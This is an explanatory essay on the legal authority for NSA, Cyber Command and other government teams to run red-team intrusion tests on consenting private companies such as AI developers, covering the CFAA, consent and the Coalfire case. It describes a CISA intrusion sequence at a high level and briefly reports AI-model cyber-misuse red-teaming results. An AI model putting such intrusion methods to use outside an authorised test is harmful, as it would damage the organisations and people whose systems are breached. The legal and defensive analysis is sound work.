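# Legal authority for US intelligence and military cyber units to test private companies' security

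## What a government security test is, and the two legal questions it raises

A red team test is an authorised attempt to break into an organisation's systems using a real attacker's methods. Companies buy these tests from private security firms or use their own teams, and the US government runs them on its own networks. Some of the government's most capable attack teams belong to the National Security Agency (NSA), US Cyber Command and the armed services. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the most sensitive government systems, and Cyber Command is the military headquarters for operations in computer networks. These teams have the skill to test a private American company that asks for it, but it is much less clear whether they have the legal power to do so.

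AI has made the question practical. A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A foreign intelligence service is about the most capable thief a developer could face. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) recommended that government teams help test developers' defences. They named NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security. They point out that some government teams draw on classified intelligence about how Chinese and Russian operators work, which no commercial tester can offer. They also expect some developers to hesitate because they fear exposing trade secrets or attracting more government scrutiny.

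### How a red team test works

An organisation first asks for a test, then agrees with the testers on written rules of engagement that set the targets, methods, dates and stopping conditions. A few insiders, called trusted agents, know about the test. Everyone else, including the security staff, has to treat what they see as a real intrusion, because the testers are also measuring how they react.

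What happens next is usually secret, but CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes one test in detail. A US critical infrastructure organisation (one that provides essential services, such as power or water) had asked for the test, which lasted about three months. CISA's team began with no inside knowledge of the organisation's technology. It researched the organisation using public sources and sent tailored emails to 13 employees. One employee ran two malicious files, but a security control the team had not known about stopped both. The team then searched the organisation's internet-facing machines and found a web shell, a small program that lets anyone who reaches it run commands on a server. An earlier outside security check had apparently left it there.

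The team worked inwards from that server. It got 61 private keys and a working password from a badly configured file share. Within a week it had footholds on four Linux servers, and about two weeks in it took over a domain controller, the machine that checks logins on a Windows network. The trusted agents gave the team lists of the systems they most wanted it to try. The team reached some of them but never found a way to the network that held the industrial equipment.

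CISA had reported the web shell through official channels because a real attacker could also have used it. The report prompted the defenders to search for intruders, and over several weeks they removed the test team's access to all but four machines. The team and the trusted agents then agreed that the defenders would keep monitoring and reporting the team's activity but stop blocking it, so that the test could continue. In the last phase of such a test, the team deliberately tries to set off alarms. Afterwards, it sends the organisation its findings.

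Other details of this account would matter to a lawyer. The file share held hundreds of users' home directories, and the team searched them all for keys and passwords. The team also planted its software on administrators' workstations, hoping that somebody would unknowingly connect one to a network the team could not otherwise reach. And it controlled a management server that the organisation would have had to shut down in a real attack, which would have seriously affected its business. So even an invited test can expose the files of people who never agreed to it, and it runs on machines whose failure would harm the organisation.

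Tests vary in length and in how much the defenders know. Mitch and colleagues estimate from commercial providers' websites that a typical engagement lasts two to three months. A CISA test of one federal agency, which began in early 2023, lasted eight months. CISA first imitated a foreign state's hackers without telling the defenders, then worked openly with the agency's staff. In a "purple team" test, the defenders take part from the start and watch each attack as it happens. Mitch and colleagues suggest this as a first step for developers who are wary of letting the government into their systems.

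### Network tests and model evaluations

In the AI industry, "red teaming" often means trying to get a model to produce harmful output. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the company Scale AI does this. On a set of 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse, the leading open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download) broke the rules 44% of the time, and the two best closed models did so less than 1% of the time. The testers in such an exercise have ordinary access to the model and don't break into anything.

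A model evaluation tests how a model responds to prompts. A network test is a red team test of a company's systems, and may not involve prompting the model at all. Mitch and colleagues found that Microsoft and Google have separate in-house teams for the two kinds of test. They also found that Anthropic and OpenAI had built teams to test models and seemed to bring in outsiders to test their networks.

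The distinction between model evaluations and network tests matters because NSA is already heavily involved in evaluating models. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the agency was taking a key role in the government's new voluntary programme for testing models. By December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) was likening the agency's work with AI developers to "a secret regulatory regime". The administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, according to a summary of that report in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026). But in an evaluation the developer gives NSA the model to examine, so NSA does not have to get past the company's defences. Its role in evaluations, however large, is therefore poor evidence that it is allowed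 to run a network test.

### The possible testers

NSA is an intelligence agency within the Department of Defense. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists its two main missions as signals intelligence and the protection of national security systems. Signals intelligence is the interception of communications and other electronic signals, and national security systems are government computer systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information. NSA's red team simulates advanced attacks on the networks of the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and other government bodies. NSA can also assess the security of companies in the defense industrial base, which supplies the US military. Of the work these military and intelligence bodies do now, this seems closest to testing a private company on request, but it depends on the company's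 tie to the military.

Cyber Command directs the military's operations in cyberspace. Its 133 teams had over 6,200 people when they reached full strength in 2018. Some work against foreign adversaries, some support military commanders elsewhere, and some defend the Department of Defense information network (DoDIN), the department's own systems. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each have a cyber headquarters that supports these teams.

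The armed services also have their own red teams. Under an internal Department of Defense instruction, *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), NSA certifies these teams and Cyber Command accredits them to operate across the department's information network (DoDIN).

National Guard units differ from other military units because they answer to state governors unless the federal government calls them up. A Guard member on state active duty works for the governor, under state law and with state funding. Guard members can also serve under a governor with federal funding, or under the President. *Air Force Cyber Law Primer* (Davis and Biller, 2022) covers state active duty as part of the military's support to civil authorities. A Guard cyber unit might therefore get its power to test a company from a state legislature, and that power could vary by state.

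NSA and Cyber Command share a chief and a campus at Fort Meade in Maryland. General Joshua Rudd took over both organizations on 20 March 2026, according to Intelligence Online's *Joshua Rudd, l'officier des forces spéciales au chevet d'une NSA convalescente* (2026). He still held both posts in September, when Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that the agency was reorganizing around China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. Matishak's sources could not say how this would change NSA's relationship with Cyber Command. It was also unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the part of NSA that offers security services to military suppliers and is therefore the likeliest place for a company to seek help.

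### Title 10, Title 50 and US persons

The two organisations share a chief but have different powers. The US Code, the official collection of federal statutes, is divided by subject into numbered titles. Title 10 contains most of the law on the armed forces, and Title 50 contains much of the law on intelligence and national security. For example, section 394 of Title 10 concerns military cyber operations, while section 3093 of Title 50 concerns covert action, which normally requires a written finding by the President.

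Officials use "Title 10" and "Title 50" as shorthand for military operations and intelligence activities, respectively. The shorthand is rough, since both titles contain provisions on NSA, but the legal difference is real. Two operators can type the same commands under different statutes, with different limits on what they may do and oversight by different congressional committees.

One of those limits is a set of rules on how intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information about "US persons". The term covers citizens, permanent residents and companies incorporated in the United States, except companies that a foreign government directs and controls. An AI developer incorporated in Delaware is a US person, and so are most of its staff and many of its customers. An NSA team that reads employees' email to look for passwords is doing something close to what the rules exist to control,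 even if nobody at NSA is interested in the email itself.

### Prohibition and authority

There are two separate legal questions about any such test, and arguments about government red teams often run them together.

One question is whether any law forbids the test. The obvious candidate is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. 1030, the main federal law against hacking. Much of the CFAA depends on whether access was "without authorization", and a company can authorise access to its own computers, as commercial testers rely on it to do.

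A company's consent settles only part of the prohibition question, because a company can authorize access only to what is its own. It may keep its data on machines that belong to someone else. Its systems carry messages from customers and employees, and separate federal laws protect communications in transit and in storage. The Fourth Amendment also restricts searches by government testers, though it ordinarily does not restrict a private firm working for a private client.

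The other question is whether any law authorises the agency to run the test and spend money on it. A federal agency needs affirmative authority, meaning a law or lawful order that gives it the power to act, whereas a private security firm may do whatever the law does not forbid. The agency also needs authority to spend. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under appropriations made by law, and 31 U.S.C. 1301 confines each appropriation to the purposes for which Congress made it. These limits matter particularly for red teams. Mitch and colleagues note that government teams charge military suppliers and critical infrastructure organisations nothing, so public money covers the whole cost.

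A company's consent cannot expand a federal agency's powers. Offering to pay would not obviously help either, since 31 U.S.C. 3302 generally requires officials to pass money they receive to the Treasury unless another statute lets the agency keep it.

CISA can answer this question much more easily. In its account of the three-month test, it cites provisions in 6 U.S.C. 652 and 659 that allow it to give technical assistance, on request, to the owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Because those provisions empower CISA, NSA and Cyber Command would need their own, or a lawful way to work under CISA's. The general division of labour does not favour them, since the Congressional Research Service describes Homeland Security as the lead department for protecting critical infrastructure and the Department of Defense as having a supporting role. After a major attack on that infrastructure,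 military cyber units may step in only if someone with the authority to direct them does so.

The two questions can have different answers. An NSA team that tested a willing company without affirmative authority might commit no crime under the CFAA but still act unlawfully by spending money that Congress had provided for something else. A statute directing Cyber Command to test AI developers would not let its operators read customers' private messages unless the statute addressed that issue. Purple teaming can help only with the question of prohibition, because more people know about the test and can agree to it. The agency still needs a law authorizing it to conduct the test.

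### An eight-week test

In a hypothetical test, an AI developer incorporated in the United States invites government operators to try to copy its model weights within eight weeks. The weights are stored on a cluster, a large group of linked computers, that the developer rents in another company's data centre. Only three of the developer's employees know about the test.

This engagement is legally awkward, even though it is ordinary and fairly short by the standards of the CISA cases. The data centre's owner has its own networks, security staff and perhaps other tenants, and the developer's signature does not bind any of them. If the owner's staff notice the intruders, they may well call the FBI. For eight weeks, all but three of the developer's employees will write emails and chat messages without knowing that government operators are searching the systems they use. A mistake on the cluster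 could also interrupt a training run that is very expensive to repeat.

If the test succeeded, the government would hold a copy of the developer's most valuable asset. The rules of engagement could prevent this by having the operators take a dummy file of the same size, although the developer would learn a little less about whether a thief could steal the real one.

The test would be much the same whether the operators came from NSA, Cyber Command or an Army red team, but their legal authority would differ. A Guard unit on state active duty would have to look to state law for its authority.

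## Three views on whether these agencies may and should test private companies

Few people have written about whether NSA or Cyber Command may break into a private company's network at the company's request. Most of the debate concerns related questions, such as whether NSA should watch private networks for intruders, what the military may do in cyberspace and, lately, who should evaluate AI models. That debate still implies three positions on network tests. Some people think a company's consent and the agencies' existing powers are enough. Others think Congress must expressly authorise the tests. A third group wants spy agencies and the military to stay out of domestic company networks altogether.

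### Consent and existing powers are enough

Mitch and colleagues come closest to this view. In their RAND study, they recommend that NSA, CISA and the armed services offer their red teams to AI developers who want them. This is part of the most voluntary of the study's four approaches, under which developers largely regulate themselves and the government helps in particular areas. They rate that approach low for security overall because it reaches only the firms that choose to take part.

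Their main reason is that some government tests draw on classified intelligence. The Department of Defense's Cyber Assessment Program, for example, works with several intelligence agencies to use classified reporting in its red team operations. Testers can then copy the tools and habits of a real foreign intelligence service without revealing how the government learned of them.

Government teams can also run longer tests. CISA's team spent nearly 200 days probing a federal agency's defences during an eight-month test, and Mitch and colleagues think long campaigns expose weaknesses that shorter ones miss. They add that government testers have worked on isolated classified networks, and that military red teams have been developing AI-focused assessments with national laboratories and universities since at least 2022. They expect this experience to help testers probe the protections around model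 weights without disrupting a developer's work.

Mitch and colleagues would also extend the government's free testing service to American AI developers. If the tested company agreed, the government could publish anonymised findings that could help other developers. NSA and CISA did something similar in October 2023, when they listed common security mistakes that their teams had found in large organisations.

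The obstacles they name are practical. Military red teams have trouble keeping staff and face heavy demand from their own department, and CISA lost red team staff in the government efficiency reviews of early 2025. Developers worry about trade secrets and official scrutiny, have promised to protect other people's data, and don't want a test to interrupt their operations. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree beforehand on the scope of the test and who may see the findings.

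Their list does not include legal authority, and their discussion of red teams does not address which law would let an NSA or Army team into a developer's network. Elsewhere, they say that an agency would need new authorities before it could run tailored background checks on developers' staff, and they assume that a compulsory regime with government penetration testing would take an act of Congress. They may think voluntary tests need no new authority, or they may not have considered the point, so any legal view used to support their recommendation is an inference.

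NSA's AI Security Center already offers free penetration testing to defense contractors, so a developer with a Pentagon contract might qualify for some help now. To extend the service to developers without such a contract, NSA would need legal authority to test companies that aren't military suppliers.

The best legal argument for this view comes from the debate about model evaluations. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) doubted that the President could force developers to submit models for government testing before release. They considered three statutes, including the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in support of national defence, and thought none of them fitted. But they argued that the government did not need to compel developers. The leading ones already share models voluntarily with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the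 Commerce Department, so agencies could set up a short testing period under their existing powers.

The same reasoning partly supports network tests, because a company's consent removes the need for a power to compel it, which is the hardest kind of power to find. But Ball and Frazier did not rely on willingness alone. They gave the work to two civilian agencies and looked for the legal basis for what each would do. For CISA, they found a fund that could pay for help to threatened organisations, but only once its director had judged that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently. Anyone making their argument for NSA would have to find an equivalent legal basis, along with any conditions attached to it.

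Statements from NSA and the companies don't address whether the agencies may or should test private companies' security. The NSA request that DiMolfetta reported was for access to models, not networks. According to Mitch and colleagues, Anthropic has called for systematic collaboration between AI companies and intelligence agencies, but in the context of sharing threat information.

### Congress must authorise the tests expressly

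This view has few public advocates, at least for tests that the company has requested. It rests mainly on the ordinary rule that a federal agency needs affirmative authority to act. A supporter could point out that a statute expressly lets CISA help infrastructure owners on request. CISA would hardly have needed that provision if an invitation were enough, so the lack of a matching one for NSA or Cyber Command suggests that they can't test a company just because it invites them. This argument is good but not decisive, because Congress sometimes spells out powers an agency arguably already had.

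The people who carry out the tests also face legal risk. Picard (2015), in *Cyberspace*, wanted Congress to exempt the military from the CFAA and define its role in cyberspace, so that service members would not face lawsuits for following orders. Picard was writing about military cyber operations in general, whose targets have not normally consented. A tester with the company's written permission runs much less risk. But in the eight-week test of an AI developer, the developer does not own the cluster, and a sergeant moving through the network may not be able to tell who owns the next machine. It seems unfair for the sergeant to bear the consequences if the lawyers have misjudged whose permission they needed.

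Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, made a related case in an opinion article that The Washington Times (2021) reported on. He argued that foreign hackers exploit the sharp legal division between foreign and domestic cyber work, and he sketched new legal authorities for monitoring and inspecting domestic networks. These authorities would have a time limit, and the government could use them only for cybersecurity policy. Gerstell, who knew NSA's powers well, therefore thought this kind of domestic work called for new law. His article is only indirect evidence about tests, however, because monitoring may well need more legal support than a test the company has asked for.

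NSA has been careful in public about asking for more domestic powers. After General Paul Nakasone, who then led both NSA and Cyber Command, testified to Congress about cyber defence, The Daily Beast quoted an NSA spokesperson as saying that he had not sought additional authorities for either organisation. In the statement, which again concerned monitoring, the spokesperson pointed to the domestic powers of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security and left decisions about any new powers to policymakers.

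One bill that deals more directly with AI developers is the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which House members from both parties proposed in June 2025. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised it for "putting NSA on the case" of security at AI developers. But AGORA's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) describes a requirement for NSA's director to produce a playbook, identifying vulnerabilities in AI technologies and devising strategies against cyber threats, and to report progress to Congress. The summary describes no provision for NSA teams to enter companies' networks. The bill had not become law by January 2026.

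A statute could also settle who decides when an agency and a company disagree. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raised this problem about the voluntary programme for testing models, which gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its wider release. Nobody knew what would happen if officials and the developer were still arguing about a flaw when the 30 days ran out. The Brennan Center wanted Congress to set testing standards and a clear structure of leadership and accountability. A network test could lead to a similar dispute if NSA found a way to steal a model's weights and the developer thought the repair was too expensive. Under a purely voluntary arrangement, NSA couldn't make the developer fix this serious weakness.

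Asking Congress for a power is slow, and it is risky for the agencies. An agency that asks and does not get the power will find it harder to claim that it had it all along. Government lawyers who think existing law is probably good enough therefore have some reason not to ask.

### Spy agencies and the military should stay out

The third position has far more named supporters, but they were mostly arguing about surveillance. In April 2012 the House passed the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act (CISPA), a bill on sharing cyber threat information. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that it would let military agencies, including NSA, collect records of Americans' everyday internet use. The ACLU's *Keep Domestic Cybersecurity Efforts in Civilian Hands* (2012) called for a civilian agency to lead. It quoted Eric Rosenbach, a Pentagon cyber official, who said a foreign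 intelligence focus on domestic networks was "almost certainly not the right approach".

The preference for civilians was older than that fight. The Computer Security Act of 1987, for example, gave a civilian agency the job of setting security standards for most unclassified federal computers. The ACLU cited a more recent case, in which the Obama administration moved a pilot programme for sharing classified threat data with military suppliers from the Pentagon to Homeland Security, saying that existing law made a civilian agency better placed to run it. The ACLU argued that if civilians should handle even the companies that build weapons, they should certainly handle everyone else. That example is weaker now because NSA itself offers security services to military suppliers.

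Gregory Nojeim, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, made the most careful version of the case in *Answers for the Record to Questions Posed at 11/17/09 Cybersecurity Hearing* (2009). He told a senator that NSA's culture of secrecy would cost it the trust of companies. NSA had recently eavesdropped on communications between people in the United States and people abroad without the court orders the law required, and the companies that helped faced enormous potential liability. A company's lawyer might well remember this the next time NSA says a proposal is legal.

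Nojeim accepted that NSA might have expertise that companies needed. He wanted NSA to pass on its techniques and its attack signatures (data that helps defenders recognise a particular attack), if necessary to company staff with security clearances. But he opposed putting NSA, "or any other government entity", into the flow of traffic on a private network.

A network test doesn't fit clearly on either side of that line. It ends after a few weeks and is meant to teach the company to defend itself, which is roughly what Nojeim wanted from NSA. But testers who take over a mail server are in the flow of traffic while they control it. The line applies to any government body, so a test by a CISA team would raise the same problem.

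Other critics distrust NSA because it both attacks and defends. After revelations that NSA had weakened important security standards, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2013) urged the government's standards agency to clarify NSA's part in a new cybersecurity framework. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, told a House subcommittee on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that an agency can either help fix a software flaw it discovers or keep the flaw secret and exploit it. Guariglia said NSA had kept some flaws secret for surveillance, and criminals and hostile states later found and used them.

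A network test could easily force the choice Guariglia described, although he was not talking about such tests. An NSA team testing an AI developer's network might discover an unknown flaw in software that thousands of other organisations run. The developer would want the flaw fixed, while NSA's intelligence operators might prefer to keep it secret. The rules of engagement could require NSA to disclose whatever it found, but NSA might not sign such rules.

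Most of these critics would still let NSA play a supporting role. The ACLU noted that a 2010 agreement already gave Homeland Security access to NSA's expertise, and that Michael Hayden, a former NSA director who wanted the agency to have a leading role, accepted that NSA could assist under Homeland Security. Hayden's successor, Keith Alexander, called Homeland Security the lead for domestic cybersecurity, according to the ACLU's *Intel Officials Admit "Cyber Pearl Harbor" Unlikely Soon*. Greer (2010) was friendlier to the intelligence agencies. He thought their role was critical and wanted NSA to earn public trust through transparency, oversight and clear roles.

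For network tests, the natural compromise would be for CISA to run the test under its own powers, with NSA supplying intelligence and perhaps people. That would keep the advantage that Mitch and colleagues value most and make a civilian agency answerable for the result.

The main difficulty is capacity, because a lead agency that is short of testers can't test many companies. *NSA, ACLU leaders weigh in on cybersecurity, privacy protection* (2012) reported that Senator Susan Collins said at a panel that year that Homeland Security officially led civilian cyber defence but the Department of Defense had most of the technical knowledge. CISA has since built a capable red team. But by June 2026 the agency had lost a third of its staff under the Trump administration, according to the Brennan Center, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. A lawmaker at a House hearing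 that month still described CISA as the lead civilian agency for the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

AI developers are also a hard case for the civilian argument. Michelle Richardson of the ACLU told the House Homeland Security Committee that most cybersecurity programmes deal with everyday crime and insecure networks, which "do not merit a military response". Her point is persuasive for a hospital with old software, but less so for a company that a foreign intelligence service is expected to steal from.

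Commercial testers would avoid the problem of government access, so the choice between them and government testers depends on how much classified intelligence adds to a test. Nojeim asked the government to identify, as publicly as possible, any expertise that NSA has and cannot share with companies. An answer would also help with this choice, because a commercial team could use whatever NSA could share.

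### Where the views part

For the eight-week test, people who rely on consent would want the developer to sign, and probably the data centre's owner too. The civil-liberties groups worry about people who haven't been asked, such as the employees and customers whose messages are on the developer's systems. Getting signatures from all of them would be impractical, and telling the employees about the test would spoil it.

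People also disagree about what the testers may see. If the testers could reach the model weights without opening anyone's messages, much of the objection about surveillance would no longer apply, but the distrust of NSA as an attacker would remain.

On the separate question of the agencies' powers, the consent view could be right about CISA, which can cite a statute, and wrong about NSA or Cyber Command.

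Somebody also has to pay if the test ruins a training run. A supporter of consent would settle this in the contract. A supporter of legislation would reply that an agency can't promise money that Congress has not given it, and that the developer could lose a lot of money even if the agency doesn't charge for the test.

Finally, the views lead to different legal instruments. If existing powers are enough, the government would need to bring AI developers into a group that an agency already serves, by giving them defence contracts or treating them as critical infrastructure. Contracts would make NSA the likely agency, and critical infrastructure status would make it CISA. Neither route obviously brings in Cyber Command. A new statute could name the agency and set the limits directly, and it could also exclude NSA. Inside Defense reported that Richardson asked Congress to write civilian control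 of federal cybersecurity programmes into law, and that members of both parties seemed to like the idea.

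## Whether a company's consent satisfies the hacking laws

A company's consent satisfies the hacking laws for computers that it owns and runs itself, because the owner can authorise both the access and the damage that the CFAA would otherwise forbid. Testers risk violating the law if they reach a machine, folder or outside service that the company's consent doesn't cover. A realistic test of an AI developer would bring them close to many of these.

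### The offences a test would otherwise commit

Section 1030(a) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code lists seven kinds of offence. A red team without permission would mostly commit the one in (a)(2), obtaining information from a "protected computer" by intentionally accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023), a guide written for Congress, explains that courts treat practically any computer connected to the internet as protected and count merely reading information on a screen as obtaining it.

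Prosecutors need not show that the intruder meant to steal or cheat, so a tester's good intentions are no defence. Under (a)(2), the only difference between a criminal and a red team who open the same file is that the red team had the owner's permission. The maximum sentence for a first offence is normally one year, but it rises to five if the information is worth more than $5,000, and a leading developer's model weights are worth far more than that.

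Paragraph (a)(5) covers damage, which the U.S. Code defines broadly as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Berris gives the example of a hacker who makes a computer operate against its owner's wishes. The hidden software that CISA's team planted on administrators' workstations might therefore have counted as damage if the team had lacked permission, even though it broke nothing.

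A company that lets testers into a system has not necessarily authorised them to change it, for example by switching off a server. Under (a)(5)(A), it is a crime to knowingly send a program or command and thereby intentionally cause damage without authorisation. The rules of engagement should therefore list the changes testers may make, such as installing software, creating accounts or disabling security tools.

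Unintended damage, by contrast, is a crime under (a)(5)(B) and (C) only if the person had no authorisation to access the computer. A tester who has permission to be on the cluster but crashes it by mistake commits neither offence, however expensive the crash, although somebody may still have to pay for it. If the tester knowingly goes onto a neighbour's server without permission, an accidental crash there can be a federal crime even if the tester was careful.

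The fraud and password-trafficking offences, (a)(4) and (a)(6), matter less because they require an intent to defraud. A test email deceives the employee who opens it, but the testers are not trying to cheat anyone. Section 1030(b) also covers attempts and conspiracies, so the developer's staff could share the testers' liability if they knowingly put somebody else's computers on the target list.

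### Testers who go beyond the agreed scope

The leading case on exceeding authorised access concerned a police sergeant, Nathan Van Buren. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), he used his valid login to a law enforcement database to look up a licence plate for money. His department allowed searches only for police work.

In Van Buren v. United States, the parties disagreed about the word "so" in the CFAA, which says that people exceed authorised access if they use their access to obtain information they are "not entitled so to obtain". The government read "so" as covering any condition on the access, including its purpose. Van Buren argued that it referred only to obtaining the information by computer, and the Supreme Court agreed with him by six votes to three. People who may open Folder Y therefore do not violate the CFAA by opening it for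 a bad reason, but they do if they get into Folder X, which is off limits to them.

The *Van Buren* majority called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". In *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, Kerr (2021) welcomed the decision for treating the CFAA as a trespass law, under which the wrong is passing a closed gate rather than breaking a promise. But in footnote 8 the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether limits in contracts and policies also do.

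Van Buren's employer gave him a login and limited its use. A red team usually starts without a login and has to break through access controls, so it depends on the written agreement to make its access lawful. If the agreement covers four servers and a tester cracks the password on a fifth, the tester has entered a server that was closed by any definition, without permission from anyone entitled to give it. Footnote 8 leaves open whether limits found only in contracts or policies also count, but that question doesn't affect this case because the server was protected by a password.

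Suppose a server is within scope, but the rules of engagement put its personnel folder off limits. If the account that the team has taken over can open the folder, only the contract forbids access. The Congressional Research Service thinks that a rule barring a particular folder altogether might count as a gate, although other passages in the opinion suggest that the offence requires some kind of hacking. Kerr favours a test based on authentication, meaning whether somebody got past a login meant to keep them out. That test could be worse for a red team than for an employee, because the team took over the account.

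Lower courts have not settled which barriers make access to a computer unauthorised. Berris describes a 2022 ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states that copying public web pages was not access "without authorization", even after the site's owner had demanded in writing that the copying stop. A federal court in Utah was stricter, and thought a jury could find it unauthorised to open obviously sensitive pages by guessing their addresses, even though the pages had no password. Testers who come across another company's badly protected server should not assume that they may use it.

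Permission can also expire. Berris cites a case in which a court held that a dismissed chief executive was no longer authorised to use the company's computers. By the same reasoning, testers who went back in through forgotten software after the eighth week would be trespassing.

The offence in (a)(2) requires intentional access, and Berris quotes a Senate report that distinguishes this from mistaken, inadvertent or careless access. A sergeant who enters another company's machine but reasonably believes it belongs to the developer probably commits no crime. That defence becomes much weaker if the sergeant carries on after a login screen shows the other company's name.

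Under *Van Buren*, misusing information that one had permission to see is not a CFAA offence. If the agreement lets NSA operators search a mailbox for passwords, an operator who passes an interesting message to intelligence analysts does not commit that offence. The three dissenting justices would probably have disagreed, since they compared such a person to a visitor who may enter land for one purpose but uses the visit for another. As the law stands, protection against such misuse has to come from the agreement and from the rules on wiretapping and intelligence collection.

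### Who can give consent

The CFAA does not define authorisation or specify who may give it. For a company's own computers, authorisation comes from an officer with the power to bind the company. This needs care in a secret test, because a trusted agent in the security department may not have that power.

Consent is harder to settle when a company rents its computers. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company used Facebook members' accounts with the members' permission, and carried on after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop and tried to block it. A federal appeals court held that the members' permission was no longer enough. The court compared this to borrowing jewellery from a friend's safe deposit box, which takes the friend's permission to open the box and the bank's permission to enter the building. The case is older than *Van Buren*, and a court might now put more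 weight on the technical blocks than on the letter. But the comparison suits an AI developer whose weights are in somebody else's data centre.

The developer decides who can log in to the machines it rents, so its permission probably covers them until the data centre's owner objects. If the lease forbids security tests, the developer would breach it by allowing them. Whether the testers would also be committing a crime again depends on the question in footnote 8.

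Testing equipment that belongs to the data centre's owner requires the owner's consent. This equipment includes network switches, shared storage, building controls and often small management processors that can restart or reinstall a server from outside. A foreign intelligence service would be very interested in it because it may offer a way round the developer's defences. Leaving this equipment out of the test lowers the legal risk but makes the test much less realistic.

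Large cloud companies publish standing rules that let customers attack their own rented systems, generally without asking first. The rules forbid attacking other customers or trying to knock services offline. The companies wrote them with customers and commercial testers in mind, though, and might react differently to Cyber Command testing on their hardware. A separate letter from the cloud company that names the agency would be safer.

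Similar limits apply to suppliers' systems. A developer that relies on outside firms for email, chat, code storage or employee logins can let testers use its accounts with those firms, subject to the firms' terms. But it can't authorize testers to exploit a flaw in a supplier's software to reach the systems behind those accounts, because the supplier owns those systems and keeps other customers' data on them.

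Employees' own devices are easy to overlook. If an employee had run the malicious files from CISA's three-month test on a home computer, CISA's team could have taken over a machine that its client had no right to let it access. Testers can reduce this risk by writing software that quits if it isn't running on one of the company's machines.

The company can also get employees' consent in advance, through a policy they accept when they connect a personal phone to its systems. This would not reveal when a test was coming. But the consent would cover only what the policy's wording allows, and a clause letting the employer inspect a phone would not clearly authorize NSA to break into it.

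### The Coalfire arrests

A 2019 incident in Iowa shows the risk of relying on consent from the wrong body. The state's court administration hired Coalfire, a security company, to test the courts' defences, including their buildings. Shortly after midnight on 11 September, Coalfire's Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn got into the Dallas County courthouse, and an alarm brought sheriff's deputies.

The two men produced a letter of authorisation. The deputies seemed satisfied after phoning state court officials, who confirmed the job. Then the sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived and had both men arrested, saying that the courthouse was under his jurisdiction and that he had not authorised a break-in.

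The testers spent about 20 hours in jail on felony burglary charges. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass, then dropped them in January 2020. The chief justice of Iowa's Supreme Court apologised to state senators for the courts' mistakes in handling the test. The paperwork was also inconsistent about when and how the testers could work.

DeMercurio and Wynn sued the county and the sheriff in 2021. In January 2026, days before the trial and more than six years after the break-in, the county agreed to pay them $600,000. Because the case settled, there is no ruling on whether state officials could consent to a break-in at a county courthouse.

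The case was about burglary and trespass, but its facts would transfer easily to a computer network. Coalfire had a real client, a genuine letter and a contact who answered the phone, but it didn't have the agreement of the people who controlled the building. A data-centre owner who found government operators on its management network could object on the same ground as the sheriff.

### The exception for law enforcement and intelligence agencies

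Section 1030(f) of the CFAA may give government testers a defence that Coalfire's testers did not have. It exempts any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a federal, state or local law enforcement agency, "or of an intelligence agency of the United States", but does not mention the armed forces.

NSA is clearly an intelligence agency. A network test is neither a criminal investigation nor meant to collect intelligence, so NSA would probably have to call the test "protective". The CFAA does not define that word, but it seems to fairly describe work meant to keep intruders out.

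The harder condition is that the activity be "lawfully authorized". An old manual from the Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section includes the same condition in its summary of the exception. Section 1030(f) exempts work that an agency already has the power to do, but it doesn't grant that power. If NSA has no authority to test private companies, it can't rely on the exception. If it has authority only where the owner consents, its authority presumably ends where the consent ends. An operator who strayed onto a server whose owner hadn't consented would then be covered by neither consent nor the exception.

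Nobody knows how strictly a court would apply this condition to an intelligence agency. Picard cites a 2014 letter in which John Brennan, then director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), relied on section 1030(f) in answering a senator. Later that year the CIA's inspector general found that agency employees had improperly accessed computer files belonging to Senate investigators. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal investigation. That decision suggests prosecution is unlikely but does little to clarify what the exception means.

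The omission in section 1030(f) has led to disagreement about the armed forces. Picard argued in 2015 that service members can use the exception if they are assigned to an intelligence agency such as NSA and act under its authority. In Picard's view, those acting under purely military authority can't, and people harmed by their operations could sue them personally. On this reading, two sergeants at Fort Meade could do the same work with different legal protection, depending on whether they were working for NSA or Cyber Command.

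Picard relied on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nardone v. United States* (1937), in which federal agents had tapped alcohol smugglers' telephones. A 1934 law provided that "no person" could intercept a message and divulge it without the sender's permission. The government argued that Congress could not have meant to hamper the government's own detectives. The Court replied that "no person" included federal agents, and that only Congress could make an exception.

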